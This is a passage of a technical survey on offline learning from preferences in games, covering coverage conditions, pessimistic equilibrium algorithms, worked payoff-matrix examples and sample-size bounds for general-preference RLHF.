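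Huang and colleagues turn this into a guarantee for their algorithm χPO. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the loss in expected reward relative to any comparison policy π\* is at most of order

V e^(2R) √(C log(N/δ)/n),

where C is the average density ratio of π\* to the behaviour policy, N is the number of candidate policies, n is the number of records, δ is the allowed probability of failure, and V bounds the range of rewards that the candidates imply. Coverage of other policies does not appear. The guarantee assumes that the candidates include the best policy for the regularised objective, and that the regularisation is tuned to π\*. Huang and colleagues describe the exponential factor as intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model.

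The guarantee is stated in terms of reward, but it also bounds the duality gap. Under Bradley–Terry, a response scores at most u/2 against one whose reward is lower by u. The strongest opponent therefore scores at most half of the learner's reward loss relative to the best policy, and the duality gap is at most the whole loss.

The proof compares both π\* and the learned policy with the behaviour policy. The difference between the expected rewards of π\* and the learned policy equals the difference between these two comparisons, so the data need not include direct comparisons of π\* with the learned policy. The data cover the first comparison by assumption, and pessimism controls the error in the second. Under general preferences, the preference between two policies is not generally the difference between their scores against a third. In the three-response example, a and b both score zero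 against the behaviour policy, but one of them loses to c every time.

The contrast persists when the labels are noisy. *Square χPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studies labels that are flipped at random to protect privacy or partly replaced by an adversary. Its guarantees for Bradley–Terry preferences still require only single-policy coverage, but for general preferences it adapts the iterative method of Huang and colleagues, which needs a stronger condition.

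Single-policy coverage also becomes more demanding when people compare whole trajectories, the complete records of states and actions in a task. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites a lower bound by Zhan and colleagues showing that the data must then cover the optimal policy's trajectories, not just its individual steps. For example, if a task has ten steps with two actions at each, and the data were collected by choosing every action at random, the density ratio is 2 at each step but 2¹⁰ = 1,024 for the full trajectory.

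### Games whose rewards are seen only through preferences

*Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a separate problem that also uses trajectory comparisons. In a preference game the preference is itself the payoff, whereas here several players play a Markov game with its own rewards, which need not be zero-sum, and the learner learns about those rewards only from preferences. Each record contains two trajectories and a label for each player showing which trajectory was better for that player. The labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, applied to the player's total reward over each trajectory. The aim is to find a Nash equilibrium of the underlying game.

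Zhang and colleagues assume that rewards and transitions are linear in known features, and measure how uncertain the data leave a policy's rewards and transitions. They measure uncertainty about transitions using the features of each step in the data, and uncertainty about rewards using the differences in features between the two trajectories of each record, because a label depends only on the difference in reward. Ordinary offline learning needs only coverage of the individual steps. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* that coverage of the feature differences is also needed here because the data contain no rewards.

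Zhang and colleagues prove (Theorem 1) that covering the equilibrium policy alone is not sufficient for learning an approximate equilibrium. The proof is a reduction from ordinary offline games, where the dataset includes rewards. Suppose some algorithm could learn from preferences with single-policy coverage. Then one could take an ordinary dataset, pair up its trajectories, generate preference labels from the rewards using the Bradley–Terry formula, and run the algorithm on the result. This would solve ordinary offline games under single-policy coverage, which is known to be impossible.

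The formal version uses two one-step, zero-sum games. The row player again maximises:

| Game 1 | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 0.5 | 1 |
| **Row 2** | 0 | 0.5 |

| Game 2 | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Row 2** | 1 | 0.5 |

The equilibrium is the top-left cell in Game 1 and the bottom-right cell in Game 2. The data contain only these two cells, which pay 0.5 in both games, so every label is a coin toss. If the learner's policies give probability p to the second row and q to the second column, the gap is (p + q)/2 in Game 1 and 1 − (p + q)/2 in Game 2. These gaps add up to 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more. If the payoffs are read as win rates, one of two responses always beats the other, but the data compare each response only with itself.

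Zhang and colleagues also call unilateral coverage necessary. Their two games do not prove this, because the data lack both deviations from each equilibrium. Applying the reduction to Cui and Du's games does prove it. Labels generated from the three observed cells have the same distribution in both games, so the gap of 0.25 carries over with only one deviation missing.

The formal proof needs a correction where it states that, with enough records, the uncertainty about the equilibrium falls below any chosen constant. Under the paper's definition, with the regularisation constant set to 1, the uncertainty never falls below 1/√2, or about 0.71, because the labels determine the difference between the two cells' rewards but not their common level. The common level does not affect which policies are equilibria, so the conclusion still holds under a measure that ignores it. *Sail into the Headwind*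 (2024), following Zhan and colleagues, gives such a measure for a single agent, based on how well the data determine a policy's reward relative to that of a baseline policy.

Under Bradley–Terry preferences, single-policy coverage is enough for a single learner but not for a preference game. The model assigns a reward to each trajectory, which includes all players' actions, and not to each player's action separately. The rewards of two joint actions therefore do not determine the reward when one player switches and the other does not, and the learner needs that reward to recognise an equilibrium.

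## Positive proofs for finite and linear games: paired lower and upper confidence bounds

Data on the equilibrium's whole cross are enough for learning, although one missing cell can make it fail. Cui and Du prove this with Pessimistic Nash Value Iteration. The algorithm uses the data to build one version of the game that underestimates every payoff and another that overestimates every payoff, then takes one player's policy from each.

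### The algorithm in a one-step game

With payoffs between 0 and 1 and a single step, the algorithm does the following:

1. For each cell, average the recorded payoffs and count the records.
2. Give each cell a bonus, which is a margin of error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the count n grows.
3. Subtract the bonuses from the averages to get a lower matrix, and add them to get an upper matrix. Neither may leave the range of possible payoffs, so a cell without data is 0 in the lower matrix and 1 in the upper one.
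4. Find an equilibrium of each matrix, for example by linear programming.
5. Output the max player's half of the lower equilibrium and the min player's half of the upper equilibrium, and discard the other two halves.

The min player wants payoffs to be small, so adding a bonus to its payoff estimates is cautious rather than optimistic. Each player therefore assumes the worst for itself about whatever the data do not show.

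Cui and Du set the bonus to 4√(H²ι/n), where H is the number of steps, ι is log(HSAB/δ), S is the number of states, A and B are the two players' numbers of actions, and δ is the failure probability. In a one-step, two-by-two game with 99% confidence, a cell needs about 38,000 records before this bonus falls to 0.05. Cui and Du chose the constant to make the proof simple. In the same game, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, gives the same margin after about 1,300 records.

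With high probability, the max player's policy earns at least the value of the lower matrix against any opponent, and the min player's policy concedes at most the value of the upper matrix. The difference between the two values is therefore an upper bound on the duality gap. This bound holds whether or not the data satisfy unilateral coverage, so a small difference certifies that the output is close to equilibrium even when coverage cannot be checked. A large difference may only mean that the confidence bounds are loose.

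### A worked example

In the first of the two games in Cui and Du's impossibility proof, the top row has payoffs 0.25 and 0.5, and the bottom row has payoffs 0 and 0.75. The equilibrium is (a1, b1). Suppose the bonus is 0.05 in every cell with data and the averages are exact.

If the data never contain (a2, b2), unilateral coverage holds, because that cell is outside the cross. The lower and upper bounds are:

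| | b1 | b2 |
|---|---|---|
| **a1** | 0.20 to 0.30 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| **a2** | 0 to 0.05 | 0 to 1 |

In the lower matrix, a1 gives the row player a higher payoff than a2 in both columns, and the column player's best response to a1 is b1, so the value is 0.20. In the upper matrix, b1 gives the row player a lower payoff than b2 in both rows, and the row player's best response to b1 is a1, so the value is 0.30. The algorithm outputs (a1, b1), which is the equilibrium, and certifies a gap of at most 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10. As the records accumulate, the certified gap shrinks towards zero, even though one of the four cells remains completely unknown.

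If the data instead never contain (a2, b1), the bounds are:

| | b1 | b2 |
|---|---|---|
| **a1** | 0.20 to 0.30 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| **a2** | 0 to 1 | 0.70 to 0.80 |

The lower matrix still has its equilibrium at (a1, b1), with value 0.20. In the upper matrix, a2 now has a larger entry than a1 in both columns, so the equilibrium is (a2, b2), with value 0.80. The algorithm outputs a1 and b2, the pair with the gap of 0.50 described earlier, and the certificate is 0.60. More records on the other three cells would lower the certificate to 0.50 but no further.

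A missing cell of the cross does not always do this much harm. If the missing cell is (a1, b2), the lower matrix has a mixed equilibrium in which the row player plays a1 with probability 7/9, and the column player again plays b1 in the upper matrix. The certificate is about 0.14 and the true gap about 0.06. With unlimited data on the other three cells, both converge to 0.0625, so the algorithm never reaches the equilibrium but comes much closer than in the worst case.

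### Why only the cross matters

The proof compares the lower matrix with the true one. Let v\* be the value of the true game and μ\* the max player's equilibrium policy. Let μ_L and ν_L be the two halves of the lower matrix's equilibrium, and v_L its value. Suppose that in every cell the average is within one bonus of the true payoff, which the choice of bonus makes very likely. Then each lower payoff is at most the true payoff, and falls short of it by at most two bonuses. Three inequalities follow:

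- In the true game, μ_L earns at least v_L against any opponent. It does so in the lower matrix, and the true payoffs are no smaller.
- In the lower matrix, μ\* earns at most v_L against ν_L, because μ_L is a best response to ν_L there.
- In the true game, μ\* earns at least v\* against ν_L, because it earns at least v\* against everyone.

The max player's loss is v\* minus what μ_L earns against its worst opponent. By the first inequality, this is at most v\* − v_L. By the other two, v\* − v_L is at most the difference between what μ\* earns against ν_L in the true game and in the lower matrix. So

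max player's loss ≤ 2 × (the average bonus when μ\* plays against ν_L).

The same argument, applied to the upper matrix, shows that the min player's loss is at most twice the average bonus when the min player uses its equilibrium policy and the max player uses the discarded policy from the upper equilibrium. The duality gap is the sum of the two players' losses.

The first bound involves only rows that μ\* uses, and the second involves only columns that the min player's equilibrium policy uses. Together these rows and columns form the cross. Bonuses outside the cross can be arbitrarily large because neither bound depends on them.

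For a single agent, the corresponding bound is twice the penalty on the best option. Here the bound involves an opponent, ν_L, which the algorithm computes and then discards. Which columns ν_L uses depends on the record counts and on the noise in the averages. For example, take the following game, in which (a1, b1) is an equilibrium:

| | b1 | b2 |
|---|---|---|
| **a1** | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **a2** | 0.2 | 1 |

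Suppose the data contain no records of (a2, b2), and the bonus is 0.05 in the left column and 0.10 at (a1, b2), which has fewer records. The top row of the lower matrix is then 0.45 and 0.40, and the bottom row is 0.15 and 0. Its equilibrium is (a1, b2), so ν_L is b2. If (a1, b1) had fewer records instead, ν_L would be b1. Sparse data lower a cell's payoff in the lower matrix, which makes it attractive to the min player, so ν_L tends to favour the columns with the sparsest data. Because these columns are not known beforehand, a guarantee stated in advance must require data on all columns.

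The example also shows why the algorithm does not take both players' strategies from the equilibrium of the lower matrix. In that matrix b2 looks safe for the min player because the missing cell counts as 0, but in the true game a2 earns 1 against b2, so the pair (a1, b2) has a gap of 0.5. In the upper matrix the missing cell counts as 1, so the min player chooses b1.

A preference game requires only one matrix of confidence bounds. Because ℓ is skew-symmetric, negating a lower bound on ℓ(b, a) gives an upper bound on ℓ(a, b), so the upper matrix is the negative transpose of the lower one. Both players can then use the same policy.

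### Several steps, and the rates

In a Markov game with H steps, the algorithm works backwards from the last step. At each state it fills in a lower and an upper payoff matrix, whose entries are the immediate reward plus the estimated value of the next state. The lower matrix uses the lower values already computed for the next step, and the upper matrix uses the upper values. The algorithm uses counts from the records to estimate the probability of reaching each next state. It divides the records into H equal parts and uses a different part for each step, so that the errors in these probabilities are independent of the values they multiply.

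The three inequalities apply at every step, so we can sum the bounds over steps. The max player's loss over the whole game is therefore at most twice the expected sum of the bonuses when μ\* is played against ν_L.

The unilateral coefficient C\* turns this sum into a rate. If the play of μ\* against ν_L visits a cell with frequency d, the data must contain that cell with frequency at least d/C\*. Its bonus is then at most of order √(C\*H³/(nd)), where H² comes from the range of the payoffs and the third H from dividing up the data. Multiplying by d, the cell adds at most √(dC\*H³/n) to the loss. The sum of √d over all cells and steps is largest when play is spread evenly over the SAB cells of each step, in which case it is H√(SAB). The gap is therefore at most of order

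√(C\*SABH⁵/n),

ignoring logarithms, as do the other rates below. Halving the gap takes four times as much data.

A second version of the algorithm reduces this to √(C\*SABH³/n), which in a ten-step game cuts the number of records needed by a factor of about 100. It makes two separate savings:

- *Less splitting.* The algorithm first runs the simple version on a third of the data to get rough reference values. It then uses another third, undivided, to estimate how much reference value each cell leads to. This is safe because the reference values do not depend on those records. Only the correction to the reference values still needs data divided by step, and since the correction is small, so is its error.
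- *Smaller bonuses.* The new bonus depends on how much the next state's value actually varies and not on how much it could. Over a whole play the variances add up to at most H², whereas H separate worst cases would add up to H³.

The guarantee applies once there are at least about C\*SABH⁴ samples.

This version has the best possible rate in two settings. Under uniform coverage, where every cell makes up at least a share m of the data at every step, the gap is at most of order √(H³/(nm)). In turn-based games, it is at most of order √(C\*SH³/n). Both match known lower bounds for a single agent. The bound for turn-based games has no factor AB because these games always have a pure equilibrium, and the discarded opponents can be pure too. The play in the bound then visits only one cell per state, so the sum of √d has S terms per step instead of SAB. Cui and Du left open whether the factor AB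 is necessary for games with simultaneous moves.

### Removing the factor AB

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Offline Zero-Sum Markov Games* removes the factor by using a different opponent in the bound. The lower matrix's value v_L is the most that any row policy can guarantee in that matrix, so it is at least what μ\* guarantees. Against any fixed row policy, some single column is a worst opponent. The proof can therefore replace ν_L with a deterministic opponent that picks this column in each state. The play in the bound then visits at most A cells per state for the max player and at most B for the min player, so AB becomes A + B. The same replacement works in Cui and Du's proof for the simple bonus, so there, at least, the factor came from the analysis and not from the algorithm.

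The paper's own algorithm, VI-LCB-Game, follows the same recipe for discounted games. These have no last step, but each reward counts for γ times as much as the one before, and 1/(1 − γ) plays the role of H. The algorithm reuses all the data at every iteration, without splitting or reference values. It finds an equilibrium to within ε with a number of samples of order

C_clip S(A + B)/((1 − γ)³ε²),

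for any accuracy ε, with no minimum sample size. The paper also proves a lower bound that matches this up to logarithms, provided that C_clip is not too small.

C_clip is a clipped version of the unilateral coefficient. In each density ratio, it caps the frequency with which the deviation visits the cell at 1/(S(A + B)). This is harmless because the frequencies add up to one, so a deviation can visit only a few cells often, and a modest share of the data on each of them is enough.

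The paper calls the improvement slight, but it can be large in small games. The table compares two one-step examples from the background section, each with data spread evenly over the cross. The last three rows give the number of records each bound requires, up to constants and logarithms, as a multiple of 1/ε².

| | Five responses, pure equilibrium | Rock-paper-scissors |
|---|---|---|
| C\* | 9 | 3 |
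| C_clip | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| C\* × AB | 225 | 27 |
| C\* × (A + B) | 90 | 18 |
| C_clip × (A + B) | 9 | 9 |

Both crosses have nine cells, and estimating one cell to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε² records, so nine is the natural coefficient for both. The unclipped coefficient greatly overstates the difficulty of the game with the pure equilibrium.

*Provably Efficient Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning via Strategy-wise Bonus* (Cui and Du, 2022) removes the factor another way, by using a bonus for each strategy rather than each cell. Separate bonuses for each cell guard against all the estimates being wrong in the same direction at once, but most of the errors cancel when two policies spread their play over many cells. Suppose n records are divided equally among m quantities, and we want a lower bound on their average. Penalising each quantity separately lowers the average by about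 √(m/n), while penalising the average directly lowers it by only about 1/√n.

So the algorithm assigns one bonus to each pair of policies (μ, ν), proportional to

H√(log N × the sum over cells of μ(a)²ν(b)²/n(a, b)),

where n(a, b) is the number of records on the cell. N is roughly the number of policy pairs that differ enough to need separate treatment, and log N is at most of order A + B. The factor log N is the price of a bound that holds for all pairs simultaneously. If both players have ten actions, and both the play and the data are uniform, the combined bonus is about 4.5/√n, against 10/√n for separate ones.

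With this bonus, the lower game is no longer an ordinary matrix game, and its maximin and minimax values can differ, but the algorithm does not need them to be equal. It finds the max player's policy with the best worst case in the lower game, and the min player's policy with the best worst case in the upper one. The form of the bonus ensures that the worst reply is always a single action, so ordinary gradient methods can find both policies efficiently. The gap is at most of order √(C\*S(A + B)H⁴/n). This bound requires a factor of H more data than the best possible, and Cui and Du expect a variance-based bonus to remove this factor.

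The guarantee is also more flexible than a condition on the exact equilibrium. For any pair of policies π in a class chosen beforehand, and up to a small optimisation error, the output's gap is at most

(the gap of π) + 4H²√(S × log N × C(π) × ι/n),

where C(π) measures how well the data cover the unilateral deviations from π, and ι is again a logarithmic term. If the data cover no exact equilibrium's deviations but do cover those of a pair whose gap is 0.02, the algorithm reaches a gap of about 0.02. A smaller class also needs less data, since log N is then smaller. The equilibrium does not have to be in the class.

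### More than two players

Lower and upper matrices no longer suffice when a game has more than two players or payoffs that do not sum to zero, because there is no single value that one player guarantees and the other concedes. For these games, Cui and Du, in the same paper, compute an upper estimate of what each player could earn by deviating from a given joint policy and subtract a lower estimate of what that player earns by following it. The sum of these differences over players is an upper bound on the total that players could gain by deviating. The algorithm outputs the joint policy with the smallest sum.

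Unilateral coverage is also sufficient in games with many players. If player j has A_j actions and the dataset is large enough, the total gain from deviating is at most of order √(H⁴S²C ΣA_j/n), where C is the many-player unilateral coefficient. For ten players with ten actions each, ΣA_j is 100, while the number of joint actions is ten billion.

However, the coefficient C is itself ten billion if the equilibrium is pure and the data are spread evenly over all ten billion joint actions. It is at most 100 only if the data were collected in the ideal way, with one player at a time trying out its actions while the other nine follow the equilibrium.

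Computation is also an obstacle, because in the worst case the algorithm has to go through every joint policy in its class. No efficient method is known for finding equilibria of such games even when all the payoffs are known, so this difficulty does not come from the data.

### Linear games

Zhong and colleagues avoid counting records per cell by using their linear model, in which d known features describe each state and pair of actions. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Minimax Value Iteration, has the same structure as Cui and Du's. It works backwards, forms lower and upper payoffs, solves a matrix game for each, and outputs the max player's half of one solution and the min player's half of the other. The difference is that it estimates the payoffs by regression on the features and replaces the count-based bonus by

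β√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ).

Here φ is the cell's feature vector, β is a constant, and Λ is the identity matrix plus the sum of φφᵀ over the records for that step. The quantity under the root is small when the data contain many records whose features point in the direction of φ, or in directions that combine to give φ. If every cell has its own feature, the bonus is β/√(1 + n), so the count-based bonus is essentially a special case.

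With shared features, a cell can have a small bonus without having any records. Suppose payoffs in a two-by-two game are additive, meaning each action contributes a fixed amount whatever the other player does. Then the payoff at (a2, b1) equals the payoff at (a1, b1) plus the payoff at (a2, b2) minus the payoff at (a1, b2). With n records on each of the other three cells, the root is at most √(3/n) for the missing cell and at most √(1/n) for each of the others. The dataset on which every algorithm fails in general two-by-two games is therefore sufficient for additive ones.

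Coverage now requires the data to contain records in every direction of feature space that unilateral deviations from the equilibrium use, but not the deviations themselves. Zhong and colleagues measure this by the relative uncertainty described earlier, which adds up the root above along the worst unilateral deviation. They prove that the gap is at most the relative uncertainty times a factor that depends on d and H. When the data cover all these directions well, the gap is at most of order H²d^(3/2)/√K for K recorded plays of the game, according to Nika and colleagues' summary of the result. The number of actions does not appear in this bound. For finite games, where d is SAB, Cui and Du point out that the rate is worse than their own because the bonus is not based on variances.

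The result also holds when the policy collecting the data changes over time. Each action may depend on everything recorded before it, and an adversary may even choose the actions, as long as the rewards and next states follow the rules of the game. This matters for logs from systems whose operators updated them during data collection.

These guarantees depend on the features being right. The two games in Cui and Du's impossibility proof are not additive. An additive model fitted to their three observed cells gives 0.25 + 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.5 for the missing cell, which is wrong in both games. With this model and enough data, the algorithm would output (a2, b1) and certify a gap close to zero, although the true gap is 0.25 in both games. The count-based algorithm has a larger gap of 0.5 on the same data, but the bound it certifies is at least 0.5.

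The certificate also fails if someone tampers with the records. Nika and colleagues let an adversary inspect the dataset of a linear game and replace a fraction η of it. They prove that no algorithm can then guarantee an error below the order of Hdη, however large the dataset. If the adversary can change only rewards and next states, and the data still have low relative uncertainty afterwards, a robust version of Zhong and colleagues' algorithm adds an error of order H²dη. If only the original data are known to have good coverage, the added error is of order H²d^(3/2)√η. With one record in a hundred replaced, η is 0.01 and √η is 0.1, so knowing only the original coverage makes this term at least ten times larger.

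## Positive proofs for offline learning from human preferences

Neither algorithm in the previous section suits data on language models. The count-based one needs repeated records of each cell, but a model rarely gives the same long response twice. The linear one needs known features, and nobody has a list of the features that make people like a text. Developers do have a preference model, typically a neural network that takes a prompt and two responses and predicts how often people prefer the first.

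In *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) bound the error of whole preference functions instead of individual cells. They prove that if the data cover the winning policy against every opponent, a pessimistic learner gets arbitrarily close to the equilibrium with enough data.

### The version space

The learner starts with N candidate preference functions. Each candidate P gives the probability P(x, a, b) that response a beats response b on prompt x, and satisfies P(x, a, b) = 1 − P(x, b, a). Ye and colleagues assume that the true function P\* is one of the candidates. The dataset contains n independent comparisons. In each one, two behaviour policies, which may be the same, respond to a random prompt x with a and b, and a wins with probability P\*(x, a, b).

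The algorithm has three steps:

1. Find the candidate P̂ that makes the recorded choices most likely.
2. Keep every candidate P whose predictions are close to those of P̂ on the recorded pairs. The sum of (P − P̂)² over the n records must be at most log(N/δ), where δ is the allowed probability of failure. The candidates that remain form the version space.
3. For each policy, find the lowest win rate that any opponent could hold it to under any function in the version space. Output the policy for which this worst case is best.

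The limit in step 2 is loose enough that the version space very probably contains the truth. With high probability, any candidate whose predictions are far from the truth on the recorded pairs assigns the recorded choices a much lower likelihood than the truth does. P̂ assigns them at least as high a likelihood as the truth does, so its predictions cannot be far off on those pairs.

The two three-response games from the impossibility proofs agree on a against b, but their predictions differ by 0.75 for both a against c and b against c. With two candidates and δ = 0.01, the limit on the sum is log 200, or about 5.3. Each recorded comparison of c with a or b adds 0.75² ≈ 0.56 to the sum, whichever response won. Once the fit has picked the right game, ten such comparisons are enough to remove the wrong one, and the algorithm outputs a minimax winner. If the data compare only a with b, the sum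 stays at zero however many records there are, so both games remain in the version space and the algorithm outputs the hedge described earlier, which assigns probability 1/3 to each response.

Like the strategy-wise bonus, a version space does not combine the worst cases for every cell, because its worst case must be a single function that fits all the data. If that function gives a pessimistic estimate for one comparison, it may have to give an optimistic estimate for another.

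### The theorem and its coefficient

Ye and colleagues prove their guarantee for a game with a penalty that keeps both players near the reference policy. The penalty uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Write P\*(π, π′) for the true rate at which π wins against π′, and τ for the weight of the penalty. The payoff is then

J(π, π′) = P\*(π, π′) − τ KL(π ‖ reference) + τ KL(π′ ‖ reference).

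The penalty makes the equilibrium unique, and both players use the same policy π\* at equilibrium. Step 3 of the algorithm uses the penalized payoff J instead of the plain win rate. Both players may use only responses that the reference policy can produce, which limits the deviations that the data must cover. When τ is close to zero, J is almost the plain win rate and π\* is close to a minimax winner of the original game.

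Let π̂ be the policy that the algorithm outputs. Theorem 1 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

J(π\*, π\*) − (the lowest J(π̂, π′) over opponents π′) ≤ 4β√(C/n), where β² = 2 log(N/δ).

The left-hand side is the learner's loss. Without the penalty, J(π\*, π\*) is 1/2, so a loss of 0.1 means the learned policy wins at least 40% of the time against every opponent.

The coefficient C is the largest value, over all opponents π and candidates P, of

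(the average of P − P̂ when π\* plays π)² / (the average of (P − P̂)² over the data distribution).

C is large if some candidate matches P̂ on pairs like those in the dataset but differs from it on how the winner fares against some opponent. The numerator squares an average, so a candidate that overestimates the winner against some responses and underestimates it against others has little effect on C. C is therefore never larger than the unilateral coefficient calculated from density ratios, and it can be much smaller when the candidates are simple. Suppose a million possible responses fall into ten styles, and every candidate's predictions depend only on the styles of the two responses being compared. The data then need to cover pairs of styles, and most of the million responses can be absent.

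C depends on P̂, which is unknown before the data are collected. Using the largest value of C over all pairs of candidates removes this dependence, though the resulting coefficient may be larger. It still depends on π\*, as every version of unilateral coverage does.

### Where the proof needs coverage

The proof compares the true payoff J with a lower estimate L, where L(π, π′) is the lowest payoff that any function in the version space gives. Besides π\* and π̂, it involves three opponents:

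- ν\* is the strongest opponent of π\* according to L.
- ν̂ is the strongest opponent of π̂ according to L.
- ν† is the strongest opponent of π̂ in the true game.

The loss is J(π\*, π\*) − J(π̂, ν†). In *Beyond Pessimism*, Zhang and colleagues restate the proof compactly by writing this as a sum of five differences:

| Difference | Size |
|---|---|
| J(π\*, π\*) − J(π\*, ν\*) | At most zero, because no opponent does better against π\* than π\* itself |
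| J(π\*, ν\*) − L(π\*, ν\*) | The error in estimating how the winner fares against ν\* |
| L(π\*, ν\*) − L(π̂, ν̂) | At most zero, because the algorithm picks the policy with the best worst case under L |
| L(π̂, ν̂) − L(π̂, ν†) | At most zero, because ν̂ is the strongest opponent of π̂ under L |
| L(π̂, ν†) − J(π̂, ν†) | At most zero, because the version space contains the truth |

The intermediate terms cancel when the rows are added, and only the estimation error in row two, which involves the winner and one opponent, can be positive. The learned policy π̂ appears only in the last three rows, none of which needs an accurate estimate, so the data do not have to cover π̂. This would not hold for a learner that used P̂ in place of L, because the last row would then contain the payoff under P̂, which could be large if P̂ overestimated the payoff of π̂.

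To bound the estimation error, the proof starts with the recorded pairs, on which every function in the version space is close to P̂. With high probability, each function's mean squared difference from P̂ over the whole data distribution is then at most about 4β²/n. By the definition of C, its average difference from P̂ when π\* plays ν\* is at most √C times the square root of this bound, or 2β√(C/n). The true preference function and the function that gives the lowest payoff are both in the version space, so their average difference when π\* plays ν\* is at most 4β√(C/n).

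The printed proof has a smaller constant, 2√2 instead of 4, but two of its steps are slightly stronger than can be justified. The usual argument for maximum likelihood bounds the total squared error of P̂ by 2 log(N/δ) rather than log(N/δ). The step from recorded pairs to the data distribution must also hold for every pair of candidates at once, because P̂ depends on the data. Doubling the limit in the version space and correcting both steps gives the theorem's 4β, with a failure probability of at most 2δ.

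As in the proof for finite games, the opponent in the bound depends on the data and tends to be one that is rarely compared with the winner there, so C has to include a maximum over opponents. *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* (2025) calls such coverage assumptions prohibitive and describes problems that earlier pessimistic estimators, including this one, have when those assumptions don't hold.

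### A version with bonuses

Ye and colleagues also analyse an algorithm that subtracts a bonus from P̂ and needs no version space. The bonus for a pair is the largest disagreement with P̂ that any candidate can have there, relative to its disagreement on the recorded pairs. Theorem 3 bounds the loss by

4β√(C′/n) − τ KL(π\* ‖ π̂),

averaged over prompts. The coefficient C′ lets the worst candidate differ from prompt to prompt, whereas C uses the same candidate for all prompts, so C′ is at least as large.

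The subtracted term comes from the penalty. The learned policy is the exact best response to a particular opponent in the penalised game, and any other policy does worse against that opponent by τ times its KL divergence from the best response. The loss cannot be negative, so the theorem also implies that

KL(π\* ‖ π̂) ≤ 4β√(C′/n)/τ.

With enough data, the learned policy is therefore both hard to beat and close to the equilibrium policy. The guarantee weakens as τ shrinks, which makes sense because a game without a penalty can have several equilibria.

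Ye and colleagues prefer the version-space algorithm in theory because it has the smaller coefficient and does not need an uncertainty estimate for each pair, but they consider bonuses easier to approximate in practice. Neither algorithm is ready to run on a language model as stated. Step 3 of the version-space algorithm, for example, requires a search over all policies, all opponents and all plausible preference functions. The paper's experiments test an online method instead.

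### What symmetry saves

Because of skew symmetry, the data need to cover only one player's deviations. If a candidate overrates the winner against some opponent by 0.1, it underrates that opponent against the winner by the same 0.1, so the order in which the records list the two responses does not matter.

By symmetry, a bound on the loss also bounds the duality gap. A policy that loses at most ε as the row player also loses at most ε as the column player, so using it for both players gives a duality gap of at most 2ε in win rate, or 4ε in the score ℓ. For example, a policy that wins at least 40% of the time against every policy has ε = 0.1, so its duality gap is at most 0.4 in the score.

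### How many comparisons the bound requires

Solving 4β√(C/n) = ε for n gives

n = 32 C log(N/δ)/ε².

If N/δ is a million, C is 100 and the target ε is 0.1, this comes to about 4.4 million comparisons. Changing one number at a time gives:

| N/δ | C | Target ε | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 100 | 0.1 | 4.4 million |
| 10⁶ | 10 | 0.1 | 0.44 million |
| 10⁶ | 100 | 0.05 | 17.7 million |
| 10¹² | 100 | 0.1 | 8.8 million |

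Coverage and accuracy matter much more than the number of candidates, which enters only through its logarithm. Squaring N/δ merely doubles the requirement.

But even the logarithm is huge for a neural network. Ye and colleagues simulated human labellers with a preference model based on LLaMA3-8B, which has eight billion parameters, and trained it on about 700,000 pairs. If each parameter takes 16 bits, the logarithm of the number of possible networks is about 9 × 10¹⁰, and the formula requires roughly 3 × 10¹⁶ comparisons. As they explain, they assume a finite set only for presentation, and the proof extends to infinite sets by counting only functions that differ noticeably from one another. That count could be far smaller than the number of networks, but nobody knows what it is for a large model. The formula is therefore more useful for showing how the requirement grows with C than for planning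 a dataset.

### What the condition asks of preference data

Developers often sample both responses from the same model. Let μ be that model's policy, and let C_μ be the largest density ratio that any policy can have to it. A policy can put all its weight on a single response, so C_μ is one divided by the probability of the least likely response. Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, a paper on a training method that fits differences in reward, relate it to the unilateral coefficient:

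C_μ ≤ C_uni ≤ C_μ².

Both inequalities follow from factorising C_uni. When μ generates the two responses independently, C_uni for a given prompt is the winner's largest density ratio multiplied by C_μ. That ratio is at least 1, because the winner's probabilities and those of μ both sum to one, and it is at most C_μ by definition. C_uni equals C_μ if μ is the winner, and C_μ² if the winner always gives the response that μ gives least often.

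The two coefficients, which Gao and colleagues call equivalent, are finite in exactly the same cases, but one may be the square of the other. The definition of C_μ does not involve the winner. As noted earlier, a single source of responses must give some probability to every response that a deviation may use, including responses that nobody would want from the model.

This is very demanding for long responses. Suppose a response has 20 tokens, with two equally likely options for each. Then C_μ is 2²⁰, or about a million, and C_uni is between a million and a trillion. Real responses are longer and have more options per token. Density ratios cannot give a useful guarantee at that scale, so it has to come from restrictions on the candidate functions, such as the ten styles mentioned above.

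The way the pairs are formed also matters. Suppose there are ten responses (or ten styles), one of which is a Condorcet winner, and μ gives each of them a tenth of the time. Each ordered pair makes up a hundredth of the data, so C_uni is 100. If every record instead compares the winner with a response from μ, each such pair makes up a tenth of the data and the coefficient is 10. (This counts only deviations by the second player, which is enough by symmetry.)

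The true saving is a factor of five, because independent sampling produces each comparison with the winner in both orders:

| | Both responses from μ | Winner against a response from μ |
|---|---|---|
| Winner against another response | 18% | 90% |
| Two other responses | 72% | none |
| A response against itself | 10% | 10% |
| Coefficient from density ratios | 100 | 10 |
| C in Ye and colleagues' theorem | 50 | 10 |

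The last row assumes that the candidates can take any values consistent with symmetry. Ye and colleagues' C already accounts for both orders of a pair, because a candidate that is wrong in one order is also wrong in the other. When N/δ is one million and the target is 0.1, the theorem requires 2.2 million comparisons under independent sampling and 0.44 million under the direct design.

But nobody knows the winner when the data are collected. A developer could compare every response with the best current model, but if that model is not the winner, the data fill the wrong row of the matrix. This would not matter under the Bradley–Terry model, but under general preferences such data do not determine how any response fares against the winner.

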